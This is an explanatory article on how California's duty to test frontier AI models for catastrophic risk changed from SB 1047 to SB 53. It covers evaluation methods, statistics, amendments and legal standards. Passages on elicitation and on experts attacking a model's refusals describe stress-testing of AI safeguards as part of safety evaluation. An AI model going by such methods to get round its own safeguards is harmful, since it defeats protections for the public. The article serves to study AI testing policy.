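# How California's duty to test frontier AI models changed from SB 1047 to SB 53

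## What a law can ask of AI testing

California's legislature has twice passed a bill on how companies must check their most powerful AI models for catastrophic danger. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), on September 29, 2024. He signed the second, SB 53, exactly one year later, and it took effect in January 2026. Both bills cover frontier models, the few general-purpose systems whose training takes the most computing power, and target rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a destructive cyberattack.

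SB 1047 began as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). That version would have required a developer that could not clear its model in advance to name "tests and test results that would be sufficient to reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. SB 53, which became law as the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), instead requires the largest companies to describe how they define and assess the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Each company therefore sets and publishes its own thresholds rather than having to meet a standard written into the law.

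How much California gave up in that exchange depends partly on whether any test could have cleared the first bar.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Evaluators can't cause the harm to test for it, so they choose a stand-in task. For biological weapons, the task might be answering questions about why a laboratory procedure failed, or a harmless procedure that takes the same skills. For hacking, it might be breaking into a practice network. If the task leaves out the step that stops most real attackers, a high score is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

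The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out the most the model can do. Companies train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal doesn't show whether the model could do the task. Testers therefore work around the refusals or use a version without them. They also try many prompts, connect the model to tools such as a search engine, and sometimes fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task. The California Legislature wrote this step into SB 1047's first definitions, which counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after "fine tuning and posttraining modifications performed by third-party experts". Under that definition, a model's everyday behavior was not enough to rule out a hazardous capability.

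A raw score still needs a baseline, because textbooks and search engines help people too. In the most informative design, evaluators randomly split volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and measure the difference in results, called uplift. Both bills contain a version of this comparison. Under SB 1047, a harm counted only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without a covered model, and SB 53 excludes risks from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere.

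Last, someone has to decide what result would be alarming, preferably before seeing any results. That level is the threshold.

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which OpenAI published one week before Wiener introduced SB 1047, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then the company's strongest model. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, access to GPT-4 added 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant with so few people, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody had yet worked out how large a gain would be worrying, so even a careful test by a well-funded laboratory was inconclusive.

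### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in 2% of its attempts, and testers let it try 50 times. The chance that all 50 attempts fail and the test finds nothing is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A single success, however, would prove that the model can do the task. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts should expect about 20 successes.

More attempts make testers less likely to miss a skill through bad luck. This model would have only about a 5% chance of failing 150 times in a row. But more attempts don't make up for poor elicitation, because prompts that never bring out the skill will fail however many times testers run them.

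Suppose testers examine 100 models, 50 of which have a dangerous capability, and their methods detect it in 30 of those 50 with no false alarms. The other 70 models pass, including 20 that have the capability. A pass therefore lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 50% to about 29%. That is real evidence, but few people would consider it enough to release a model that might give weapons advice. If better methods caught 48 of the 50, the probability after a pass would fall to about 4%. In practice, evaluators do not know their catch rate, because they would need to know which dangerous models they had missed.

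The asymmetry between passing and failing a test has limits. Passing proves only that the model can do the stand-in task, and a lenient grader or an answer that leaked into the training data can produce a false pass. Failing can be quite convincing evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model fails at much easier steps even after experts have fine-tuned it. SB 1047's first version pointed developers toward this kind of evidence, since they also had to rule out that a model might "come close to possessing" a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety. But the evidence gets weaker as models start to pass the easier steps, which is when a regulator would most want it.

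The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for the committee's April hearing, quotes Wiener on why the bill should require testing above 10^26 computing operations, roughly ten times what the largest models of the time had used. He argued that existing models showed warning signs but no hazardous capabilities, and that for the next generation "without testing it is impossible to rule out the chance" of such capabilities. This is a good reason to test, but it does not follow that a developer who has tested can rule out the chance.

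### Four duties a statute can impose

A legislature can write a testing requirement for developers in at least four ways, which differ in who bears the uncertainty. SB 1047, as Wiener introduced it, contained all four.

A law can require a level of safety. SB 1047 would have barred developers from training or releasing a covered model (the bill's term for the models it regulated) while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The version that reached the governor, summarized in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), still contained the ban on release. Of the four duties, only this one still applies when a company has run every test faithfully and the model is dangerous anyway. It also leaves the company to act on evidence that may be inconclusive, and a court might later judge its decision. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development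 of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards", but it is hard to make standards predictable while nobody agrees on the thresholds.

A law can require a developer to run a test. Under SB 1047, a developer without prior clearance had to test its model's capabilities after training. An inspector can easily confirm that a test took place, but it is much harder to judge the effort behind it, which the result depends on. A company that wants to find nothing can make a weak attempt to draw out the model's capabilities. The California Legislature partly anticipated this. The bill required a written procedure detailed enough for outsiders to repeat. It also treated a finding of safety as unreasonable if the developer had ignored foreseeable weaknesses in its testing, including those that a comparable developer or the federal AI Safety Institute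 had already identified.

A third possibility is to hold a company to its own plan. SB 1047 required developers to implement a safety and security protocol "as written", and SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. A court can compare a company's conduct with such a document without having to judge scientific questions, such as those in virology. The weakness is that the company writes the document. SB 1047 prescribed much of what the protocol had to achieve, while SB 53 mostly prescribes the topics a framework must cover, so any duty to test under SB 53 depends on what the developer has said it will do.

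Finally, a statute can demand disclosure. SB 1047 would have required companies to send test methods and results to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. SB 53 requires them to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results on their websites. Disclosure does not stop a release by itself, and it works only if somebody reads the documents and reacts. But it suits the evidence better than the other duties do, because a company can truthfully report that it found nothing and explain how hard it looked, without claiming that nothing is there. A summary that leaves out how hard the company looked loses most of that advantage.

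### What developers had promised before the bills

By early 2024, the industry was already familiar with the ideas of testing models before release, disclosing the results and following one's own plan. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited it as a reason to legislate. That July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House to carry out internal and external security testing before release, including for biological and cyber risks, and to report publicly on what their systems could and could not do. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

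Two of the seven soon went further. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, committing to test for dangerous capabilities each time the effective computing power used to train a model grew fourfold, and to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for the capabilities the tests found. OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it would rate models from low to critical in four areas of risk and would not release any that still scored above medium with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published a comparable document in May 2024, and Meta did so in February 2025.

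Each company could rewrite these promises, and no regulator could enforce them as duties. The one binding federal measure was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Wiener then adopted.

Both bills sought to make the voluntary practice a legal duty, but only SB 53 became law. SB 1047's first version would have required developers to follow "covered guidance", which included the testing procedures of developers of comparable models. If one developer had raised its standard, the others would have come under legal pressure to match it. In SB 53, the California Legislature declared that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently. The law therefore required large developers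 to publish frameworks.

### How the texts changed, and when

A California bill can change at almost every stage. Policy committees in the first house often amend it, and its author, the legislator who carries it, can also offer amendments. An appropriations committee then reviews its cost. According to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*, expensive bills go into a "suspense file", and the committee releases some of them, often with amendments, and blocks the rest, typically without public explanation. Most bills need a simple majority on the floor (21 of 40 senators or 41 of 80 Assembly members) to move to the other house, where the process repeats. If the second house amends the bill, the first must approve the changes.

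The final text, called the enrolled bill, goes to the governor. According to the California State Senate's *How a Bill Becomes Law*, the governor has 12 days to sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned, but has until September 30 for bills passed at the end of a two-year session, such as SB 1047. A bill that becomes law is chaptered. Two thirds of each house can override a veto, but almost never do.

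Changing one verb can change a legal duty. The April 2024 amended text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) replaced "require" with "authorize" in its summary of the determination that developers were to make before training.

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) records SB 1047's twelve dated versions and the votes on the bill.

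| SB 1047 | Version | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Feb 7, 2024 | Introduced | Wiener's original bill |
| Mar 20 | Amended in Senate | Author's amendments |
| Apr 8 | Amended in Senate | Judiciary Committee, 9–0 |
| Apr 16 | Amended in Senate | Author's amendments |
| Apr 30 | Amended in Senate | Author's amendments |
| May 16 | Amended in Senate | Appropriations Committee, 5–0 |
| Jun 5 | Amended in Assembly | Author's amendments |
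| Jun 20 | Amended in Assembly | Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 8–0 |
| Jul 3 | Amended in Assembly | Judiciary Committee, 9–1 |
| Aug 19 | Amended in Assembly | Appropriations Committee, 11–3 |
| Aug 22 | Amended in Assembly | Floor amendments |
| Sep 3 | Enrolled | Final text, vetoed Sep 29 |

SB 53 had ten. PRIA's *Artificial intelligence* gives their dates, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) the actions behind them.

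| SB 53 | Version | Origin of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Jan 7, 2025 | Introduced | Wiener's original bill |
| Feb 27 | Amended in Senate | Author's amendments |
| Mar 27 | Amended in Senate | Governmental Organization Committee, 13–0 |
| May 23 | Amended in Senate | Appropriations Committee, 6–0 |
| Jul 8 | Amended in Assembly | Author's amendments |
| Jul 17 | Amended in Assembly | Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, unanimous |
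| Sep 2 | Amended in Assembly | Appropriations Committee, 11–1 |
| Sep 5 | Amended in Assembly | Floor amendments |
| Sep 17 | Enrolled | Final text |
| Sep 29 | Chaptered | Signed into law |

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The bill came back from the Assembly in August with weaker duties, but the Senate approved the amended version by a smaller margin, 30 to 9.

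## February to May 2024: the positive safety determination

In the versions of SB 1047 that the Senate debated, nearly every duty depended on whether a developer could make what the February text called a positive safety determination. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Making the determination exempted a developer from most of the bill. Otherwise, the developer had to put protections in place, train the model under a written plan, test it afterward and then try again to make the determination.

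A capability counted as hazardous if it made any of four kinds of harm significantly easier to cause. The first was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The third was the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. The fourth was any other threat of similar severity.

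### A question about a model that did not exist yet

The developer had to decide before training began whether it could make a positive safety determination. It had to leave a safety margin, whose size the bill did not specify, and allow for later changes to the model, including further training, new tools and the removal of safeguards. Because safeguards might be removed, the developer could not rely on the model's refusals to support the determination.

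The bill did not define "reasonably exclude the possibility", so it was unclear how sure a developer had to be. *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, an early summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner, described the test as a "reasonable belief" that the model lacked the capability, which is a much lower bar. In the earlier example, where a pass still left a 29% chance of danger, a developer might reasonably believe that its model is harmless, but it has hardly excluded the possibility that the model is dangerous. The bill's references to a margin for safety and to coming close to having the capability probably favor the stricter reading, but a court would have had to decide.

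The timing made either reading hard to satisfy, because a developer with no model to test could only forecast from smaller models and from the computing power it planned to use. Wiener's case for the 10^26 threshold, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted, suggests the limits of such forecasts. He wrote that average performance rises predictably with computing power, but that performance on any individual task does so less predictably. Hazardous capabilities depend on individual tasks, so a company might forecast its model's overall scores quite well and still have little idea whether the model could rescue a failed virus culture.

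### The benchmark route

The bill let a developer make the determination before training if its model would have "lower performance on all benchmarks" than a suitable reference model. The benchmarks were the standard tests of general ability that the bill also used to decide which models it covered. The reference could be a model outside the bill's scope that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or a model that already had a positive safety determination. The reasoning is that if a stronger model is harmless, a weaker one should be too. By April 8, the California Legislature had added a requirement that the new model not have greater general capability than the reference model.

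A model trained with more than 10^26 operations could score below one trained with fewer, because a company with poor data or inefficient methods can use more computing power and still produce a weaker model. This route to a positive safety determination suited companies that were behind their competitors.

Models that already had a determination would probably have mattered more as references. Once a leading company had tested and cleared its model, any developer whose next model would score lower could have relied on that clearance and skipped the testing. This would have spared smaller companies a large expense, but it would also have passed on any mistake in the original clearance to every company that relied on it.

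A model with lower scores is not necessarily less dangerous, either. A company could train a model heavily on virology papers and end up with mediocre general scores but unusual skill in virology. The April wording on general capability would not have covered that model.

Finding a reference model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities was also difficult. The committee named GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier models at the time, but Wiener saw warning signs in such models, which makes them awkward candidates. If only older and weaker models qualified, almost no new model above 10^26 operations would have scored below them. The committee also asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. Its question concerned the definition of a covered model, but the exemption relied on the same undefined set of tests.

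### Training and testing without a determination

A company at the frontier would therefore normally have started training without a determination. It would first have had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down completely. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol and give the state a copy.

The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that either the company would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm from one. The company had to name the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, and explain how outside experts would fine-tune the model and how the procedure left room for error.

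Naming the results in advance is useful because a company that sets its threshold after seeing the scores can always choose one that its model passes. The bill allowed a company to revise its protocol but required it to send the state an updated copy within 10 business days. A developer could have moved the threshold after a bad result, but the state would have had a record of the change.

After training, the developer had to test the model well enough to decide whether it could now make the determination. This second route was the only one that relied on evidence from the model itself. If the tests supported the determination, the developer had to send the state its methods and results no later than 30 days after release, so the public could have had the model for a month before any official saw the tests. The bill did not require state approval before release.

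A company whose tests did not support the finding could still release the model if it first put in reasonable safeguards against critical harm, made the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible, and set requirements for companies building on the model. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Each year, its chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance, describe the hazardous capabilities the model had or might have, and assess whether the protocol might fail to prevent harm.

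These conditions would have been hardest to meet for developers who publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, so these developers would have had few ways to show that people could not misuse a hazardous capability.

### Perjury, honest mistakes and known weaknesses

In the February text, a developer who made the determination before training had to certify its basis to the state under penalty of perjury. The certifications after training and each year carried no such penalty. Perjury generally requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest misjudgment would not ordinarily have been a crime. But the draft's only criminal risk applied to the claim a company would make with the least evidence. A cautious company could avoid that risk by making no claim until it had tested. The committee suggested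 that Wiener might make the certification process consistent across the stages of development.

A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later violations. If that cost was $150 million, the maximum penalties would be $15 million and $45 million. A court could also order the company to delete the model, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

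The February bill made no special allowance for honest errors, but by March 20 the Legislature had added one. A developer that made a good-faith error in its determination before training would still count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had put the required protections in place. This window was short, because people often discover what a model can do months after its release, once many more of them have tried it. The rule also covered only the determination before training, so a company that misread its tests afterward could not rely on it.

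Under a separate clause, an unreasonable determination, meaning one that ignored foreseeable risks or weaknesses in testing, did not relieve the company of any obligation. A weakness could count as foreseeable if comparable developers, the federal AI Safety Institute, the new state office or a testing organization cited by either government body had identified it before the model's release.

The clause did not require the weakness to have been published, so, read literally, a competitor's confidential finding could have made a company's determination unreasonable. A university researcher's published finding did not automatically count unless one of those bodies had cited the researcher's organization, though a court could still have found the weakness foreseeable on general grounds. Judging foreseeability at release made sense for tests after training, but it was harsher on a company that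 had made its determination months earlier, before training began, because its competitors could discover a great deal during the training run.

### Two invented developers

Suppose that the text of April 8 had become law, and take two invented companies, Osprey at the frontier and Tern behind it.

Osprey plans a training run of 4 × 10^26 operations and expects it to produce the strongest model yet. No cleared model will outscore that model, so Osprey cannot use the benchmark route. It secures its systems, builds a way to shut the model down and writes a protocol. One test in the protocol has 20 problems drawn from the easier steps of a dangerous biological procedure. A trained specialist solves 12 of them. Osprey commits to claiming a determination only if its model solves no more than four after outside experts have fine-tuned it.

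If the model solves nine, Osprey cannot rule out that the model is close to a hazardous capability. It can still release the model, but it needs safeguards and must file a frank certification every year. If the model solves three, Osprey makes the determination, releases the model in October, and sends the state its methods and results within the 30 days.

Suppose that in September a rival found that letting a comparable model search a database of laboratory procedures doubled its score on this kind of problem. Osprey's testers never tried that. With the database, Osprey's model might have solved six problems, which is over the company's own limit. Osprey had followed its protocol exactly, but its determination was unreasonable because the rival had identified the weakness before October. Osprey therefore still owed every duty it thought it had avoided.

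Tern starts work the following January, before anyone has noticed Osprey's problem. It plans to use 1.5 × 10^26 operations with older methods. It forecasts scores of 70, 62 and 55 on three benchmarks, against 84, 79 and 71 for Osprey's model. Because all three scores are lower and its model is no more capable in general, Tern makes the determination, certifies it under penalty of perjury and starts training. It doesn't need a protocol, a shutdown capability or tests for dangerous capabilities. Its main remaining duty is to report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours.

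Tern finishes training on June 1. On June 20, its staff see that the model has scored 73 on the third benchmark, above Osprey's 71, so the determination was wrong. If Tern reports the error by July 1 and stops running the model until it has the protections in place, the law treats it as compliant. If its staff don't notice the error until July 10, it is too late for Tern to qualify. Tern has no duty to run the benchmarks in June, but only a company that checks promptly can benefit from the rule.

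The bill left unclear what would happen to Tern if Osprey's determination turned out to be unreasonable. Tern's model may be weaker than Osprey's, but nobody has shown that Osprey's is safe.

### The Frontier Model Division and covered guidance

These filings would have gone to the Frontier Model Division, within California's Department of Technology. The February text required the Division to issue guidance, standards and best practices "sufficient to prevent unreasonable risks" from models with hazardous capabilities. That guidance could include more specific requirements for developers' duties. The Division could also set criteria that every safety protocol had to meet, accredit outside auditors for three years at a time, and publish summaries of the companies' annual certifications. Fees from developers would have covered its costs.

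The Division had no power to approve a test or stop a release, and it could only advise the Attorney General about violations. Its influence would have come through "covered guidance", all of which a developer had to incorporate when making a determination before training, or implement if it could not make one. Anything the Division published about testing would therefore have bound developers.

Covered guidance included guidance from the Division and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that houses the AI Safety Institute. It also included standards from standard-setting organizations, the testing practices of comparable developers, and any safety practice that experts in universities or nonprofits generally recognized. The bill did not explain what a company should do when these sources conflicted.

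The Division would also have had to draft model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a model's hazardous capability. Jurors would have considered whether the company's protocol was less rigorous than its competitors' and how good its capability testing was. A company could have faced such a lawsuit even if it had satisfied the state.

### The objections in April

A coalition of industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued before the April 2 hearing that the bill trapped developers in a "perpetual catch-22". They wrote that a company had to train a model before testing it, but under the bill could not train the model until it had made a determination that required testing.

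The coalition was wrong about what the bill said. The committee pointed out that the bill told a developer to determine *whether* it could make the finding, and that a developer who answered no could still train the model once it had the protections in place. But the committee conceded that most developers would probably be "unable to make a positive safety determination" before training. Developers of the strongest models in 2025 and 2026 would have struggled to make one even after training. For the companies Wiener was most worried about, the answer before training was bound to be no, so the requirements that mattered were the protocol and the tests that followed.

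The coalition had a stronger argument about covered guidance. It said nobody yet knew what would qualify as an industry best practice or a standard-setting organization, and that the state should let the federal AI Safety Institute finish its work first. Wiener replied that he had left the definition open-ended on purpose, because the field was changing and no one could yet list all the right guidelines or the bodies that would write them. The committee called the language "arguably overly vague" and worried about how often the bill relied on the word "reasonable". Wiener promised to keep working on it.

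A fixed list of tests would have gone out of date quickly, but a company facing a fine of 10% of its development costs would want to know which practices it had to follow.

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the bill's threats "speculative fiction" and said that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including harm by people who later built on their models. It also objected that the bill would favor the companies already in the lead by putting heavier duties on newly trained models than on models derived from existing ones.

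The committee answered the first complaint by citing the extinction-risk statement and the companies' White House commitments. It also noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the US Senate in 2023 that his company spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before release. This shows that extensive testing was feasible, but not that the tests could support the finding set out in the bill, and OpenAI had not claimed to have ruled out every hazardous capability. Wiener responded to the complaint about competition by saying that only a handful of developers, with models costing more than $100 million, would have any duties.

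The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, supported the bill but said that its $500 million thresholds would be "extremely challenging to practically assess in preliminary testing". A test can show that a model finds flaws in software, but it can't easily estimate the cost of an attack that might follow. The institute wanted to remove the dollar threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. It also objected to companies "grading their own homework" and asked for audits by the Division or compulsory audits by accredited third parties. The committee thought independent audits might prove critical.

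### The amendments of April 16

Two weeks after the hearing, Wiener amended the bill. The table compares the California Legislature's April 16 text with the version of April 8.

| Provision | April 8 | April 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Question before training | Developer "shall determine" | Developer "may determine" |
| Name of the finding | Positive safety determination | Limited duty exemption |
| Standard for the finding | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" | No change |
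| Covered guidance | Guidance from NIST and the Division; practices of comparable developers; practices that outside experts recognize; standards from standard-setting bodies | Guidance from NIST and the Division, and industry best practices, if relevant to models that may have hazardous capabilities |
| Perjury | Finding before training | Also the certifications after training and each year |
| Federal body whose findings make a weakness foreseeable | AI Safety Institute | NIST |
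| Attorney General | "Shall" sue on reasonable cause | "May" sue on finding a violation |

The change from "shall" to "may" was small. Developers had always been free to decide against making the determination, and now they did not have to consider it. A company that skipped this step took on the same duties as before, and testing after training stayed mandatory. The new name probably did as much as the new verb to answer the catch-22 complaint. "Positive safety determination" sounded like a license a company needed before training a model, while "limited duty exemption" described what the finding did. The drafters overlooked the clause on testing after training, which still referred to a "positive safety determination", a term the bill no longer defined.

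The narrower definition of covered guidance addressed the coalition's concerns more directly. Companies no longer had to track every relevant standard or everything that academic and nonprofit experts generally recognized. But the same amendments required developers to take any "other measures that are reasonably necessary" to prevent or manage hazardous capabilities, in light of guidance from NIST, the Division and standard-setting organizations. This vaguer requirement brought back the standards bodies that the amendments had removed from the definition.

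The Division's role shrank slightly. Its guidance now had to be "necessary" rather than "sufficient" to prevent unreasonable risks, its accreditation scheme for auditors became expressly optional, and the state's Judicial Council could decline to adopt its jury instructions. Wiener did not add the compulsory audits that the Future of Life Institute wanted.

Other changes made the bill stricter. All certifications now had to be made under penalty of perjury, so a company could no longer avoid that risk by not claiming an exemption. Protocols also had to explain how the tests addressed the possibility that someone might use the model to modify itself or build another dangerous model. The bill now explicitly allowed courts to award punitive damages.

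The amendments also resolved a conflict that the committee had noticed. One clause excused errors that a developer reported in good faith, but under another, an unreasonable determination did not relieve the developer of any obligation. Under the new text, an error reported under the 30-day rule did not count as unreasonable. In the example, Tern's late-June report would now have protected it under both clauses, but the change would not have helped Osprey, whose mistake came after training.

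The Senate passed the bill on May 21, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), with the exemption still in it. The Assembly removed the exemption that summer, and it is absent from the later text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

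## June and July 2024: reasonable assurance for every covered model

When SB 1047 reached the Assembly, a developer could still avoid most of the bill's duties by claiming a limited duty exemption, which required finding that its model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. On June 5, 2024, Wiener changed the standard for that finding from "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had none. Two weeks later, an Assembly committee abolished the exemption and applied the new standard to every covered model.

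SB 1047 had used the phrase "reasonable assurance" since February, but only for the safety and security protocol as a whole. The June 5 text extended it to the exemption and to the tests that a protocol had to name. It also added a one-line definition: reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Earlier versions had defined neither this phrase nor the one it replaced.

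The same amendments accidentally broke part of the exemption. Until then, the bill had covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that would probably match their performance on common benchmarks. Wiener dropped the performance criterion and limited the bill to models above 10^26 operations whose computing power cost more than $100 million. But a company behind the frontier could qualify for an exemption through benchmarks only if its model would score lower on "all benchmarks relevant under" the definition of a covered model, and that definition no longer mentioned benchmarks. The Frontier Model Division had until July 2026 to specify which benchmarks counted.

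### Why the committee removed the exemption

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June 18 hearing, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gives two reasons for abolishing the exemption. One was that developers had to assess a model "before it exists", which the committee found confusing. The committee also quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's continuing complaint of a "perpetual catch-22".

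The Senate Judiciary Committee had already answered that argument in April, and developers could still train a model without an exemption. The Assembly committee repeated the argument and left out the Senate committee's answer. It also did not discuss the exemption that a company could claim after training, based on tests of the finished model.

The committee also argued that an exemption would be inconsistent. The bill assumed that models above a certain amount of computing power were risky, so it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". This is a weak argument, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and exemptions are a normal way to correct for that. The committee seemed to know how rough the guide was, since it had written a few paragraphs earlier that models trained with 10^26 operations might "end up being completely harmless".

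Its remedy was to let the Division change the computing thresholds by regulation, but only from 2027, with updates every year. Such a change could exempt a whole size class of models, but not a single harmless model within a class. Only the Legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold.

Industry groups had complained that the exemption was too hard to get. The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI development, asked in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* for changes to the exemption's requirements "to make it feasible". The committee agreed that the exemption was unworkable and removed it.

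### What every developer now had to do

The table compares the June 5 testing provisions with those the committee adopted on June 18, which went into the June 20 text.

| Provision | June 5 | June 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duties | Developers without an exemption | All developers of covered models |
| What the named tests must support | Reasonable assurance that the model has no hazardous capability and will not come close to one | Reasonable assurance that the model and its derivatives pose no unreasonable risk of critical harm |
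| Expert fine-tuning | Protocol must explain how tests include it | Protocol must explain how tests assess the risks of later modifications |
| Margin for safety | Required | No mention |
| Training while an unreasonable risk remains | Developer must "refrain" | Developer must take reasonable measures against the risk |
| Release while an unreasonable risk remains | Developer must "refrain" | Developer "shall not" |
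| Official guidance | Implement all of it | Consider it |
| Outside auditors | Optional | Certificate required before release from 2028 |

The most important change is in the second row. A company's tests had to show something about the model's abilities under the June 5 text, but about its risk under the new one. Risk also depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards work, so a model capable of giving dangerous help could still meet the standard if the company had good evidence that nobody could get that help from it.

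Under the April version of the bill, Osprey, the invented frontier company, could not have claimed an exemption if its model solved nine of the 20 biology problems, though it could still have released the model with safeguards. Under the June version, Osprey could count the safeguards as part of its case from the start. It might hire experts to attack the model's refusals for a month and set the highest attack success rate it would accept. This would produce evidence about the product customers use, which is easier to obtain than evidence about everything the model could ever do.

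But the new text dropped two useful requirements. The old text required companies to explain how outside experts would fine-tune the model to demonstrate its abilities, and how the procedure allowed for error. The new text required them to explain only how the tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications". The Legislature defined these broadly enough to include fine-tuning, new tools and the removal of safeguards, so a careful company would probably have run the same tests, but a less careful one had more room to assess the risks on paper.

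The duty to test the finished model also became vaguer. Previously, a developer had to do "capability testing sufficient to determine" whether an exemption applied. Now it had to "assess whether the covered model is reasonably capable of causing a critical harm" before using or releasing the model. This clause did not mention testing, although the protocol still had to name specific tests and the developer still had to implement the protocol as written. By July 3, the California Legislature had added "or enabling" after "causing", which closed a gap, since a model that coaches a bomb-maker enables the harm but arguably does not cause it.

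The June text also reduced what developers had to send the state at release. The earlier text required them to file their testing methods and results within 30 days. The June text required a certification of compliance by that deadline and moved the assessment's outcome and a description of the tests to a yearly filing. The Division would still have had the protocol, which described the testing procedure.

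The ban on release, however, became firmer. The committee consulted a dictionary and concluded that the verb "refrain" in the old text arguably required developers only to try their best not to release a dangerous model. The new text removed this doubt by replacing "refrain" with "shall not".

### What counted as a harm the model had caused

The committee also changed the bill's definition of a hazardous capability. In earlier versions, a capability was hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. The committee objected that this might exclude a robot that stabbed people, because its creator could have used a knife instead. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said the clause was meant only to exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere, so the committee narrowed it to exclude only harm from information in the model's output that was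 "otherwise publicly accessible".

This would have affected what a company needed to test. The old wording called for a comparison like OpenAI's trial. Under the new wording, what mattered was whether people could already find the information. A model might help an amateur a great deal by collecting, ordering and explaining scattered public facts. A trial would detect that help, but a company could argue that all of the information was public. The committee called its solution "imperfect", partly because information on the internet might have come from another advanced model. The July 3 text addressed that problem by requiring that the information be available from sources other than a covered model.

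The July amendments also narrowed the definition of cyberattack harm to cases in which a model provides "precise instructions" for attacking critical infrastructure. This made it clearer what testers should look for, but it might have excluded a model that finds a flaw and leaves the attacker to work out the rest of the attack.

### Reasonable assurance in auditing and nuclear licensing

Both uses of the phrase in US regulation require a high level of confidence, but neither gives a number. Financial auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to matter to an investor. Their professional standards describe this as a high but not absolute level of assurance, because auditors check samples and fraud can be hidden. Many auditors plan their work to leave about a 5% risk of missing a material misstatement,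 though this is a convention, not a legal definition.

Congress used a similar phrase in a 1977 law that required listed companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurances about their transactions. It later explained that this meant the degree of assurance that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. This is closer to SB 1047's use of the phrase than an outside auditor's is, because in both laws the company itself has to be confident.

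Before licensing a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must find reasonable assurance that the operator can run it without endangering public health and safety. In 1976, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that the phrase meant proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In 2009, in a dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the commission refused to equate it with 95% confidence or any other percentage. It said the standard depended on sound technical judgment and compliance with its regulations.

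Those regulations largely define what reasonable assurance requires. A reactor applicant knows which accidents its plant must survive and has decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail. An auditor has a ledger to sample and accounting rules that define a correct entry. Someone who follows the rules properly has usually obtained reasonable assurance, even if a fraud later comes to light.

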